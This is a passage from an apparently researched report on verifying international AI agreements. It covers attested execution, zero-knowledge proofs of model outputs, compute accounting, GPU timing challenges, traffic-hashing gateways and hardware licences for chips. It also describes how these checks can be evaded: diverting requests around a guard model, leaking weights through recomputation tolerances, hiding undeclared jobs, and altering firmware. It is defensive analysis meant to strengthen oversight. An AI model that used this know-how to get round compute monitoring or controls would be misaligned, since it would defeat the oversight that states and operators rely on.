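The models and their standing instructions, called system prompts, remain private. Their hashes are in the log, so an outsider can tell whether Meta has changed the model, but not how the model behaves. A state that wants to keep its own model secret would have the same difficulty satisfying S.

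The log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Hess and colleagues point out that Cloudflare and Meta could together rewrite its history, because nothing ties one entry to the next. They recommend that each new entry include a hash of the log's previous state, so that changing an old entry would alter every later hash. The October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log that a third party maintains. A, B and S could each keep a copy of the log for the data centre in H and compare their copies.

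Businesses that buy access to the leading models do not yet get such checks. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI and OpenAI and found that none offered attested execution through its standard model interface. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, since the necessary technology already exists.

### Filters and access rules without reading messages

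An inspector can check that a program applies a filter using the same procedure a phone can use to check that the program keeps messages private. Gloria Z proposes this as a way to prevent misuse without surveillance. In the example, B's officials would send encrypted prompts to the machine, and the measured program would pass every prompt and answer through the filter. An inspector from S would read the code and check the attestation, but would never receive a prompt. A second protected model could decide what to do with suspicious requests.

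The program can enforce access rules in a similar way. It could refuse any request that lacks a signature from B's licensing office. It could also require cryptographic proof that the user is over 18, without learning the user's name. Neither S nor the operator would have to match identities with messages.

Meta's service already includes a guard model that screens outputs. NCC Group (2025), another security firm, covered the guard model's instructions in a separate audit. The logging flaw Hess and colleagues found affected this model too, because an insider could have diverted a request meant for the guard to a machine that only wrote summaries. Both machines would have been genuine and had valid reports, but the output would have skipped the filter. An inspector therefore has to verify how the machines connect as well as what each one runs.

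Attestation could show S that every prompt went through version 4 of the filter, but not that version 4 recognises a question about weapons disguised as one about fertiliser. S would have to test the filter for that, and keep testing it as people found ways around it.

### Proving facts about a secret model

S may also want B to test its model for dangerous abilities before using it, but B may regard the model as a state secret. Property attestation can satisfy both by producing a signed statement that a particular operation on particular inputs gave a particular result, without having to reveal the inputs.

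Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built such a system for large generative models, using an Intel processor with TDX and one NVIDIA H100. Suppose S asks for a test of B's model. A measured program loads the model and the test questions into protected memory, hashes both, runs the test and hashes the score. The processor then signs a report that covers these hashes, the name of the operation, a fresh number from S and the GPU's attestation.

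S checks that the program and the test have the hashes it expects, and that the score B sent matches the hash in the report. S learns that a model with a certain hash scored, say, 31%, without seeing the model. When B later puts a model into service, another report can show that it has the same hash. PAL\*M can produce similar evidence about how B prepared its data, trained or fine-tuned a model, or generated an answer.

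Training data are harder to handle because they may not fit into protected memory. Training software usually leaves them on disk and reads records in random order. If the program hashed the whole dataset in advance, the operator could replace records before the program used them. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record, together with its position in the dataset, when it reads the record. It multiplies these hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

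In a simplified example, three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and the prime is 11. The product of the hashes is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, whatever order the records are read in. If the operator replaces the third record with one whose hash is 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 10. The real system uses a prime of more than 600 digits.

The overhead depends mostly on how much computing the job does for each record or model the system hashes. The times below come from the team's tests with data on disk.

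| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.8 min | 369.6 min | 2.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
| Separate single-prompt test with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
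| Calculating statistics on a book dataset | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

The single-prompt test has such a high overhead because the measurements take about 27 seconds, mostly to hash the model, regardless of how much work the model then does. When the training data fitted into protected memory, the increase for GPT-2 was only about 0.01%. All these overheads are in addition to the slowdown from confidential mode, because the comparison runs also used TDX.

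Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host computer, its disks and the network. They checked their protocol against this attacker with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. But they trust the Intel and NVIDIA hardware, and they exclude physical attacks, attempts to block the service, and side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or patterns of memory use). These are large exclusions for shared compute, because the operator in H has physical access to the machines.

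The system seems ready for testing finished models that fit on one GPU. The evidence for training is much weaker, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the team left training across many machines to future work. Even for testing, the report proves only the score. It will still be valid if the questions miss a dangerous ability or if B has trained the model to answer them badly. Ansari found that none of the large providers' evaluation services signs its results.

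### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Property attestation cannot be trusted if someone has broken the chip or if its designer is dishonest. A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on the chip or its designer. It proves mathematically that a computation had a certain result and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. B would first publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the model's weights (its parameters) without disclosing them, and then prove that the model with those weights produced a given answer.

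The prover turns the computation into equations that hold only if every step is right. Checking them all would take too long, so the verifier combines them into polynomials and tests these at random points. Suppose an honest computation gives x² + 3x + 2 and a false one gives x² + 4x + 1. The two are equal only at x = 1. If the verifier chooses x = 7, they give 72 and 78, so it rejects the false proof. Real systems choose from so many values that a false proof has almost no chance of passing.

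These proofs have become much cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved that Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, had correctly processed 4,096 tokens. Making the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Across the three models tested, making a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents.

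Sable does not hide the weights completely, so it isn't a zero-knowledge system. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg also describes, does hide them. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and one H100 proves about 111 tokens per second. By default, however, each proof checks only one output token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) presents a design for commercial services in which proving work grows only with the weights a request uses. The design needs at least 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

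Proofs also require exact arithmetic, whereas GPUs round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. Sable therefore needs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. B would have to serve the whole-number version to its users, because a proof about that version doesn't cover the original.

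In September 2026, Ansari classed zero-knowledge proofs of model outputs as needing roughly five to ten more years of research. The results published two months later make that look too pessimistic for running models, at least for occasional checks. If B committed to all its answers and S then picked one in 1,000 for proof, proofs that took 50 times the normal computation would add about 5% to B's total.

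For training, proofs are so slow that a verifier could check only small samples of a large run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. The proving times are for a challenge of only 512 tokens. At the slowest of these speeds, covering a training run of a trillion tokens would take about 8,000 years on the same hardware.

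Zero-knowledge proofs cannot simply replace attestation, even where they are practical to compute. They hide B's model from S, but whoever makes the proof must have the model and the prompts. On an unprotected machine in H, the operator could read both. Attestation with a TEE hides both from the operator and slows the work much less than the proofs do. The proofs are most useful where a state does not trust the chip's designer, or as a spot check on machines that also use attestation.

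### Which rules a program can check

These tools work best for rules about things inside the machine, such as files, programs, signatures and numbers. The table applies this to some rules the states might agree on.

| Rule | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Only model M runs here | Whether the weights have M's hash | Whether other work runs on the same machines |
| B ran test T on model M | Signed hashes of M, T and the score | Whether T detects the danger |
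| B trained M only on dataset D | The hash of every record as the program reads it | Whether D contains anything harmful |
| Every prompt goes through filter F | Whether the measured code always calls F | How often F makes mistakes |
| Only licensed officials use M | A signature on every request | Whether officials share their keys |
| No training run exceeds a set size | The number of operations in a run | Whether B has split one run into several |
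| No military use | Nothing directly | The user's purpose |

Some of the "yes" answers still need engineering work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying and verifying computing workloads, making audits verifiable and enforcing limits on computing use among the field's unsolved problems. PAL\*M and the newer proofs solve parts of these, mainly for finished models and cooperative users.

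"No military use" is hard to check for a more basic reason. A checking program can use only what it receives, such as the code, data, results and credentials. Suppose a transport ministry and an army each train a model to find lorries in satellite images, using the same program and pictures, and get the same weights. A checker that receives only the program, data and weights must give both the same answer, although the ministry will use its model to count traffic and the army will use its model to choose targets. Better cryptography cannot help, because the difference lies in what people do with the model afterwards.

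The checker could also refuse requests from the army, but the army could use the transport ministry's credentials or ask for a copy of the finished model. The rule would also stop the army from using the machines to run payroll or treat patients in its hospitals. A content filter might catch a request to design a warhead, but it would probably miss a request to schedule fuel deliveries, which an army needs just as much.

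A narrower program leaves less room for abuse. Meta writes that the integrity of its code lets it enforce "purpose limitation", meaning that the approved code determines what happens to users' messages. If that code only summarises messages, nobody can use it to train a model, but it will still summarise anyone's messages, including a soldier's. General-purpose training software limits its users far less, and A and B want the data centre for training.

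States that want to ban military use could write narrower rules that name the permitted tenants, models, datasets and filters, and machines could check much of that list. EuroHPC's requirement that use focus on civilian applications would have to be rewritten as similar rules before a machine could check any of it. S would still need inspectors or intelligence from outside the data centre to find out whether a permitted model ended up in a weapon.

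## Proving that nothing else was run

Suppose A and B have agreed that neither will secretly train a large model in H, and B hands A 400 attestation reports for March, one for each job it says it ran. A checks them all and finds nothing wrong. A knows that B ran these 400 jobs, but not whether it ran any others, because B chooses which reports to hand over.

Completeness is the assurance that nobody ran undeclared work. Attesting each declared job does not provide it, however secure the chips are. Similarly, genuine receipts prove what somebody bought, but to find out whether they bought anything else, you also need to know how much money they started with and how much is left.

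In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give a verifier two tasks: checking that the declared uses are accurate and allowed, and checking that there are no undeclared ones, whether on known machines or in hidden data centres. Finding hidden data centres is mainly a job for inspectors and intelligence services. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so even perfect evidence about B's 400 jobs is of little use to A without evidence about what the machines did the rest of the time.

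### What one per cent of the machines can do

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its theoretical maximum. One per cent of the 10,000 accelerators in H is 100 chips, which could perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many.

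Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly achieve around half of the theoretical maximum in real training, so the run would take nearly eight months. Even so, A would have to notice 100 chips among 10,000, and accounts that covered 99% of the data centre's work could miss them completely.

Baker and colleagues address an easier problem. They want to verify rules on "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. In H, their methods might reveal that B had diverted half of its 5,000 accelerators, but probably not that it had diverted 100.

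### Accounting for every chip-hour

The main proposal for known machines is compute accounting, which compares the work B can prove it did with the work its machines could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use it to prove that it took no part in a forbidden training run. The developer shows that none of its jobs contributed to such a run, and that the jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the jobs need not account for every chip-hour, as long as those left unverified are too few for a violation.

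B's 5,000 accelerators provide 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose A verifies jobs that needed 3.4 million of them and accepts that chips were idle or broken for another 150,000. That leaves 50,000 unexplained. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours even at the theoretical maximum speed, so B cannot have completed one in March. But it could complete one in six months if the same gap appeared every month, so A has to carry the unexplained hours forward each month.

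Counting the hours available is fairly easy. Baker and colleagues suggest metering each server's electricity supply, with cameras and seals that would show tampering. Determining how many hours a declared job really needed is much harder, because chips run at from below 1% to around 90% of their maximum speed, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

Suppose B declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations and says its chips worked at 40% of their maximum. The run would account for about 694,000 chip-hours. If the true figure was 50%, the run needed only 556,000, and B could have used the remaining chip-hours for another 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A can protect itself by assuming that B's software is as efficient as anybody's, but then an honest tenant with less skilled engineers cannot account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such a tenant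 improve its software. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also give technical know-how to a possible rival.

Other readings can narrow the gap.

| Reading | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation, from server power meters | How much chip time was available | How much work the chips did in that time |
| Detailed power use | A rough number of operations, if the type of work is known | Whether the job was AI training or, say, a climate simulation |
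| Traffic between servers | Whether the data exchanged fit the declared job | What happened inside a single server |
| Activity counters on the chip | Operations, memory use and data transfers | Whether somebody altered the counter |

To estimate operations from power, the verifier multiplies the energy a chip used by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. That ratio changes with temperature, clock speed and the type of arithmetic. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is as large as the entire contribution of the 100 chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no published study of how often power readings falsely indicate a training run.

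Software that combines power, network and chip readings does better. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that rate they would still misjudge about 20 of B's 400 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested them on users trying to disguise their work.

Network taps, devices that copy traffic between servers, give more detail but produce too much data to store. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Using these samples to show that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

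The most direct evidence comes from the chip itself. An H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips sign such measurements. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers designed them to find software faults and the chip's firmware can access them.

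A chip could also number its attestation reports. If its protected memory shows that it has issued 412 and B hands over 400, A knows that 12 are missing. This would come close to proving that nothing else was run, provided that the chip could do no work without the firmware that issues and numbers the reports. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips are robust enough to guarantee this against a state attacker.

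### Testing whether a chip is idle

In the March accounts, A accepted 150,000 chip-hours as idle or broken. A could test part of that claim with timed challenges. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents challenges designed for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer it is plugged into.

Their most useful challenge tests what a chip holds in memory. The verifier first fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data, then sends a fresh random number at an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes. The GPU has to combine this number with the stored data, reading the data in an order nobody could have predicted, and return a hash. The answer comes quickly if the data are still in the GPU's own memory, but takes longer if they have been moved to the computer's main memory, because they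 then have to travel over a slower connection. In 550 measurements on an H100, response times in the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds.

The team then ran language models on the same GPU. A model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the test data out of the GPU's memory, which caused the delay. A fast, correct answer is therefore good evidence that no model of that size was in the chip's memory when the challenge arrived. But the test leaves about 20 gigabytes free, which is enough for a model of several billion parameters. The test also works only on chips that are supposed to be idle, because a large declared job would need the memory. For busy machines, Baker and colleagues suggest a related check, where the verifier confirms that most of a cluster's memory contains the declared model.

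Monfared and colleagues also tried three kinds of puzzle that measure a GPU's speed instead of its memory: searching for a number with a particular hash, performing a long series of steps that must be done in order, and multiplying very large matrices. Other work on the chip delays the answers. On an older GPU, the T4, a model with 7 billion parameters slowed the hash puzzles more than one with 1.1 billion did. But to monitor a chip continuously, the verifier has to keep it solving puzzles, which uses power and slows legitimate work, whereas the memory test had almost no effect on speed.

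Monfared and colleagues present these signals as heuristics, not proof. They set no threshold for a suspicious answer and did not measure the false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal in H. If A tested 1,000 idle chips once a minute and one test in 1,000 gave a false alarm, A would receive 1,440 a day. Their hardware fingerprint also identifies only the GPU model, so A could not use it to determine which of many identical chips replied.

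### Recomputing part of a declared job

Compute accounting works only if B ran the jobs it declares. Otherwise B could fill its accounts with made-up work. One way for A to check is to repeat some of the declared jobs and compare the results.

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a way to verify training, called proof-of-learning. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, and records which data it used between checkpoints. A verifier can later load one checkpoint, repeat the training steps up to the next, and check whether the resulting weights nearly match. In 2023 Shavit adapted the idea to regulation, proposing that chips regularly record hashes of the weights. Inspectors would then use a computer cluster that both sides trust to check these hashes against the developer's account of the training.

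B must commit to its records before it learns which parts A will check. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one way to do this. The developer builds a Merkle tree by hashing every checkpoint, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It publishes that hash before a public random number determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The developer can then prove that a chosen checkpoint was in the tree by supplying a few neighbouring hashes (ten, if there were 1,024 checkpoints), and it can delete the checkpoints that were not selected.

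A set of checkpoints might be consistent without coming from a real training run, so Choi and colleagues proposed further tests in 2023. The starting weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, and each checkpoint should show signs that the model was just trained on the data listed for it, since models briefly fit their latest examples better than others. Baker and colleagues consider these powerful defences but note that experiments have been limited and someone may find a new attack. A fixed random order is also impossible in some reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it goes.

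Honest results may differ slightly too, because of the GPU rounding that also complicates zero-knowledge proofs. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Such differences can grow over a long calculation. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking training, therefore accepts differences up to a limit found by experiment. Any such tolerance also lets a dishonest tenant change results within the limit.

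The tolerance may be unnecessary for running a finished model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that common software gave exactly the same results every time on the same type of GPU, except for a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The verifier has to know the type of GPU, the model's weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among GPUs, and the batch size (how many requests the GPU handled together). Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In a test of one of the most complicated parts of a model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the GPU's.

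Cankaya's result is also relevant to completeness, because the batch size often changes the rounding. If B processed an undeclared request in the same batch as a declared one, the rounding in the declared answer might reveal it. This evidence is only partial, since some batch sizes gave identical results.

These experiments did not cover training, where more programs add numbers in an unpredictable order. Deterministic alternatives exist, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

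The newest training records add much less overhead. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that adds an entry to a signed chain after every training step. Each entry contains hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights, and the system repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. But that speed depends on a piece of scrambled software that runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter it. That may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but A could hardly make the same assumption about a state.

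### How many jobs to check

A does not have to repeat all of B's work. Suppose a share p of B's records is false and A checks k records at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true record, so the probability that all k do is (1 − p)^k. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of the records are false and A checks 3,200, this gives 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%.

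| False records | Records checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,200 | 96% |
| 0.01% | 3,200 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 32,000 | 96% |

A needs the same 3,200 checks whether B has a million records or a billion, because the total hardly matters when it is much larger than k. Checking therefore takes a smaller share of the computation as the data centre grows. Cankaya calculated that repeating 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is roughly an hour's work for one H100 at its maximum speed. Cankaya's estimates imply that a few dozen ordinary processors, which would have to imitate the GPU's rounding, could do the same work in a day.

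The formula assumes that A recognises every false record it draws. It also gives A good odds only when many records are false. If one of a training record's 10,000 segments is false, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding it, so Baker and colleagues also want to run tests that take little compute on every segment.

p is the share of false entries among the records B made. Suppose B ran a million jobs, recorded 990,000 of them truthfully and never recorded the other 10,000. No record is false, so p is zero and the formula gives 1 − 1^k = 0 for any number of checks. A could repeat all 990,000 recorded jobs and find every one correct. Sampling can therefore show that few of B's records are false, but to detect unrecorded jobs, A still needs a separate measure of how much work the machines could have done, or a list of records that B did not compile.

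### Recording everything that enters or leaves

A data centre's network cables could supply such a list. If B trains a secret model in H, it will normally want to get the model out, or at least use it from outside. In their ICML paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose hashing all traffic that enters or leaves the data centre.

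Their design puts a gateway on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. One part of the gateway standardises each message's technical labels and timing so they cannot carry hidden information. Another hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator's side stores the contents. Months later, A can pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The data go to a guarded facility, which checks that they produce the same hash and repeats the computation without showing A the contents.

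B can no longer leave a message off the list, because the gateway hashes everything that passes through it. Traffic from an undeclared job would produce hashes that B could not explain with declared work. The sampling formula applies to all the traffic, and if B could not explain 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching it.

Both sides have reason to distrust the gateway. B may fear that A's equipment will copy its data, and A may fear that the operator's equipment will alter the hashes. Agreeing on a chip to do the work may not resolve this, because a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concluded that no single technique can give enough assurance that a capable opponent has not tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues instead let each side watch the other's devices. A passive optical splitter divides the light in a fibre so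 that each side receives its own copy of the signal. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else goes to A, and A can confirm that nobody changed the hashes on the way.

The gateway also needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side picks a binary number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and combine them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other cannot control the result.

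A hash of a very short message could reveal its contents. If each hash covered a single word of a model's answer, A could hash every word in the vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

The main cost is storage. The operator of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would have to keep an estimated 1,260 petabytes for a year's traffic. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. On the same assumptions, the 10,000 accelerators in H would need about €2.3 million of drives. These estimates are deliberately high, and better data formats could reduce them by several orders of magnitude. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

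The design assumes that all information enters and leaves through the gateway, so somebody has to guard the building against every other form of communication. It also assumes that the traffic is mostly a model's answers to customers, whereas A and B mostly want to train models. If a tenant's data stay encrypted all the way to a protected virtual machine, the gateway can hash only the encrypted form, and the tenant has to keep the keys so it can answer challenges later.

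Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, although other teams have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed. The largest remaining gap is that data could be hidden in the answers themselves if the guarded facility cannot reproduce them exactly and has to tolerate small differences. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case estimate for 200,000 GPUs, a one-terabyte model could leak out this way in less than three days. At the same rate per GPU, leaking it from H would take about a month and a half. Exact recomputation of the kind Cankaya demonstrated would close most of this gap.

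Even a perfect gateway could show only that no secret job's results had left unnoticed; the job itself could still have run. This safeguard is strong against a stolen or forbidden model, because the file is large, but much weaker when the useful result is tiny, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. For small results, Cankaya and colleagues fall back on evidence from inside the data centre, including compute accounting and taps between the servers.

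## Licences, quotas and joint approval built into hardware

If A's auditors discover in June that B secretly trained a large model in March, it is too late to prevent the training. A limit built into the chips could have stopped it partway.

The usual proposal is an operating licence, a signed permission that lets a chip run for a certain time or do a certain amount of work. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls expiry the only reliable remote off-switch, because the operator controls every cable into the building and could block a command to stop. With a licence, the authority stops the chip by not issuing a new one, so blocking incoming messages would not keep the chip running.

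### How a chip checks a licence

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple licensing scheme that could run in the firmware of existing chips. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). The authority signs the file. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under seven days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

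The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware. It checks that the identity number is its own, so the operator cannot use one licence on 10,000 chips. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used, and the allowance must be a sensible amount. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and counts down as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

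The record of serial numbers has to be in memory that the operator cannot rewrite. Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of such memory. If a chip has 100 bits, uses one for each licence and has to last five years, it can accept a new licence only every 18 days. The alternative is to use a nonce, as in attestation. The chip produces a random number and accepts only a licence that contains it. This needs no permanent record, but the chip has to send a message out before it can receive a licence.

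An allowance of cycles does not expire, so an operator could save up licences and keep its machines running long after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the authority require attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. An expiry date avoids the problem but requires a clock that the operator cannot set back. Licences could also carry other conditions, such as proof of the chip's location.

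### Stopping or slowing down

A complete halt would interrupt A's work on medical records as abruptly as a forbidden training run, even if the licence had lapsed because of a clerical error. Ansari describes a milder scheme from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. For training, this is hardly different from a halt, since a 30-day run would take more than eight years. Ansari compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, which switches on processor features for customers who pay. That product shows that there is a market for licensed features, but not that the lock would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

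Finer control may be possible. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and restricted its access to its own fast memory. Cutting one shared memory, the L2 cache, to an eighth of its size reduced a language model's speed at processing a prompt by up to 80%, but hardly affected its speed at writing an answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of answers but hardly affected prompt processing. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, far less than a thousandth of a second. With controls like these, states could agree to halve a chip's speed for a week before stopping it. But Ma and colleagues simulated only the running of finished models, so their work doesn't show how well the same controls would slow training.

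Another option is a fallback set of rules, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls a baseline ruleset. Under these rules, a chip without a licence could still run in a small group, or run models that the authorities had approved in advance. A's hospitals, for example, could keep using an approved model during a dispute. But nobody could force an operator to update the fallback rules, so a loophole might stay open for the life of the chip.

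### Quotas of operations

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set quotas on the number of operations a chip can perform. Once a chip had used up its quota, its users would have to ask for a new licence.

The simplest quota is a fixed number of operations for each chip. Suppose A and B agree that neither will perform more than 10²⁴ operations a month. If B has 5,000 accelerators, each is allowed 2 × 10²⁰, which an H100 running at its theoretical maximum would use up in 2.3 days. It would then be idle for the rest of the month. This would certainly prevent a large training run, but it would also prevent B from running ordinary services, because the meter counts only total operations, whether they come from one enormous job or a million small ones.

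A quota for each training run would be more useful, and it requires chips to track one another's operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to do this with a device on each chip's data connection. The device lists how many operations each chip has contributed to the data its own chip holds. When a chip sends data, the list is sent too, and the recipient merges it with its own list, keeping the higher figure for each chip.

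Chips could enforce an agreed cap on computation by keeping lists of how many operations each chip has performed and blocking further work once the total reached the cap. If each chip kept only a running total, the same work could be counted twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With running totals, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The lists would show 2,000 for one chip and 1,000 for the other, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data that training chips normally exchange.

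The method depends on knowing where data came from. A file brought in from outside as "training data" might contain the results of earlier, uncounted computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for such files, or that the system accept them only after a long delay. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and at least 30 months. The delay would seriously inconvenience an honest tenant with fresh data, who would probably prefer the auditor.

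### Three designs for the lock

A licence cannot restrict a chip if an attacker can disable the circuitry that checks it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary piece of circuitry, such as a switch that directs data left or right. The block starts with an allowance of zero, produces a nonce and waits for a signed licence to raise the allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation and shuts off its piece of circuitry when the allowance reaches zero. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry around them.

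Petrie estimates that a block needs about 9,000 logic gates to check signatures. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie also uses 0.5% as the share of the chip's area. The actual area would depend on the layout and on the wiring that carries nonces and licences, and nobody has published a measured figure.

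The blocks contain no secret for an attacker to steal, because checking a signature requires only the public key. The manufacturer builds that key into the circuit, which makes it hard to tamper with but also impossible to replace. If the states wanted a new signatory whose key was not already there, they would need new chips. Renewals would also take some administration, because the data centre in H would have 100 million blocks, each needing its own licence every time. With 16 bytes for a nonce and 64 for a signature, the licences for one renewal would total about 8 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

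A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the checking in a separate guarantee processor between the accelerator and the outside world. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. Because the guarantee processor is programmable and can read the data going in and out, it can enforce much more complicated rules than a block that only counts down. It could cap the operations in a training run or refuse to continue until the developer had run a safety test. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, so that it could check samples of what the accelerator did.

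They also suggest a version that could be fitted to existing servers by replacing the network card, which already handles all traffic between servers. This would avoid redesigning the accelerator, but the card can monitor less of what happens inside the accelerator. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through that processor.

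The cheapest approach is to reuse the performance counters already in H100s. The manufacturer would add logic that compares a counter with the maximum in the licence. But anyone who managed to load altered firmware could bypass the limit. Petrie's firmware design has a similar weakness, and Petrie accepts that the design would not withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

| Design | What it can enforce | Main advantage | Main weakness |
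|---|---|---|---|
| Security blocks across the chip | On or off, and an allowance of operations | An attacker has to defeat thousands of blocks | Needs a new chip, and its keys cannot change |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Complex rules that the parties can update | One small device to inspect and protect | One device to defeat, with unknown effects on speed |
| Existing performance counters | Simple limits on use | Little or no new hardware | Depends on firmware that was not designed to resist its owner |

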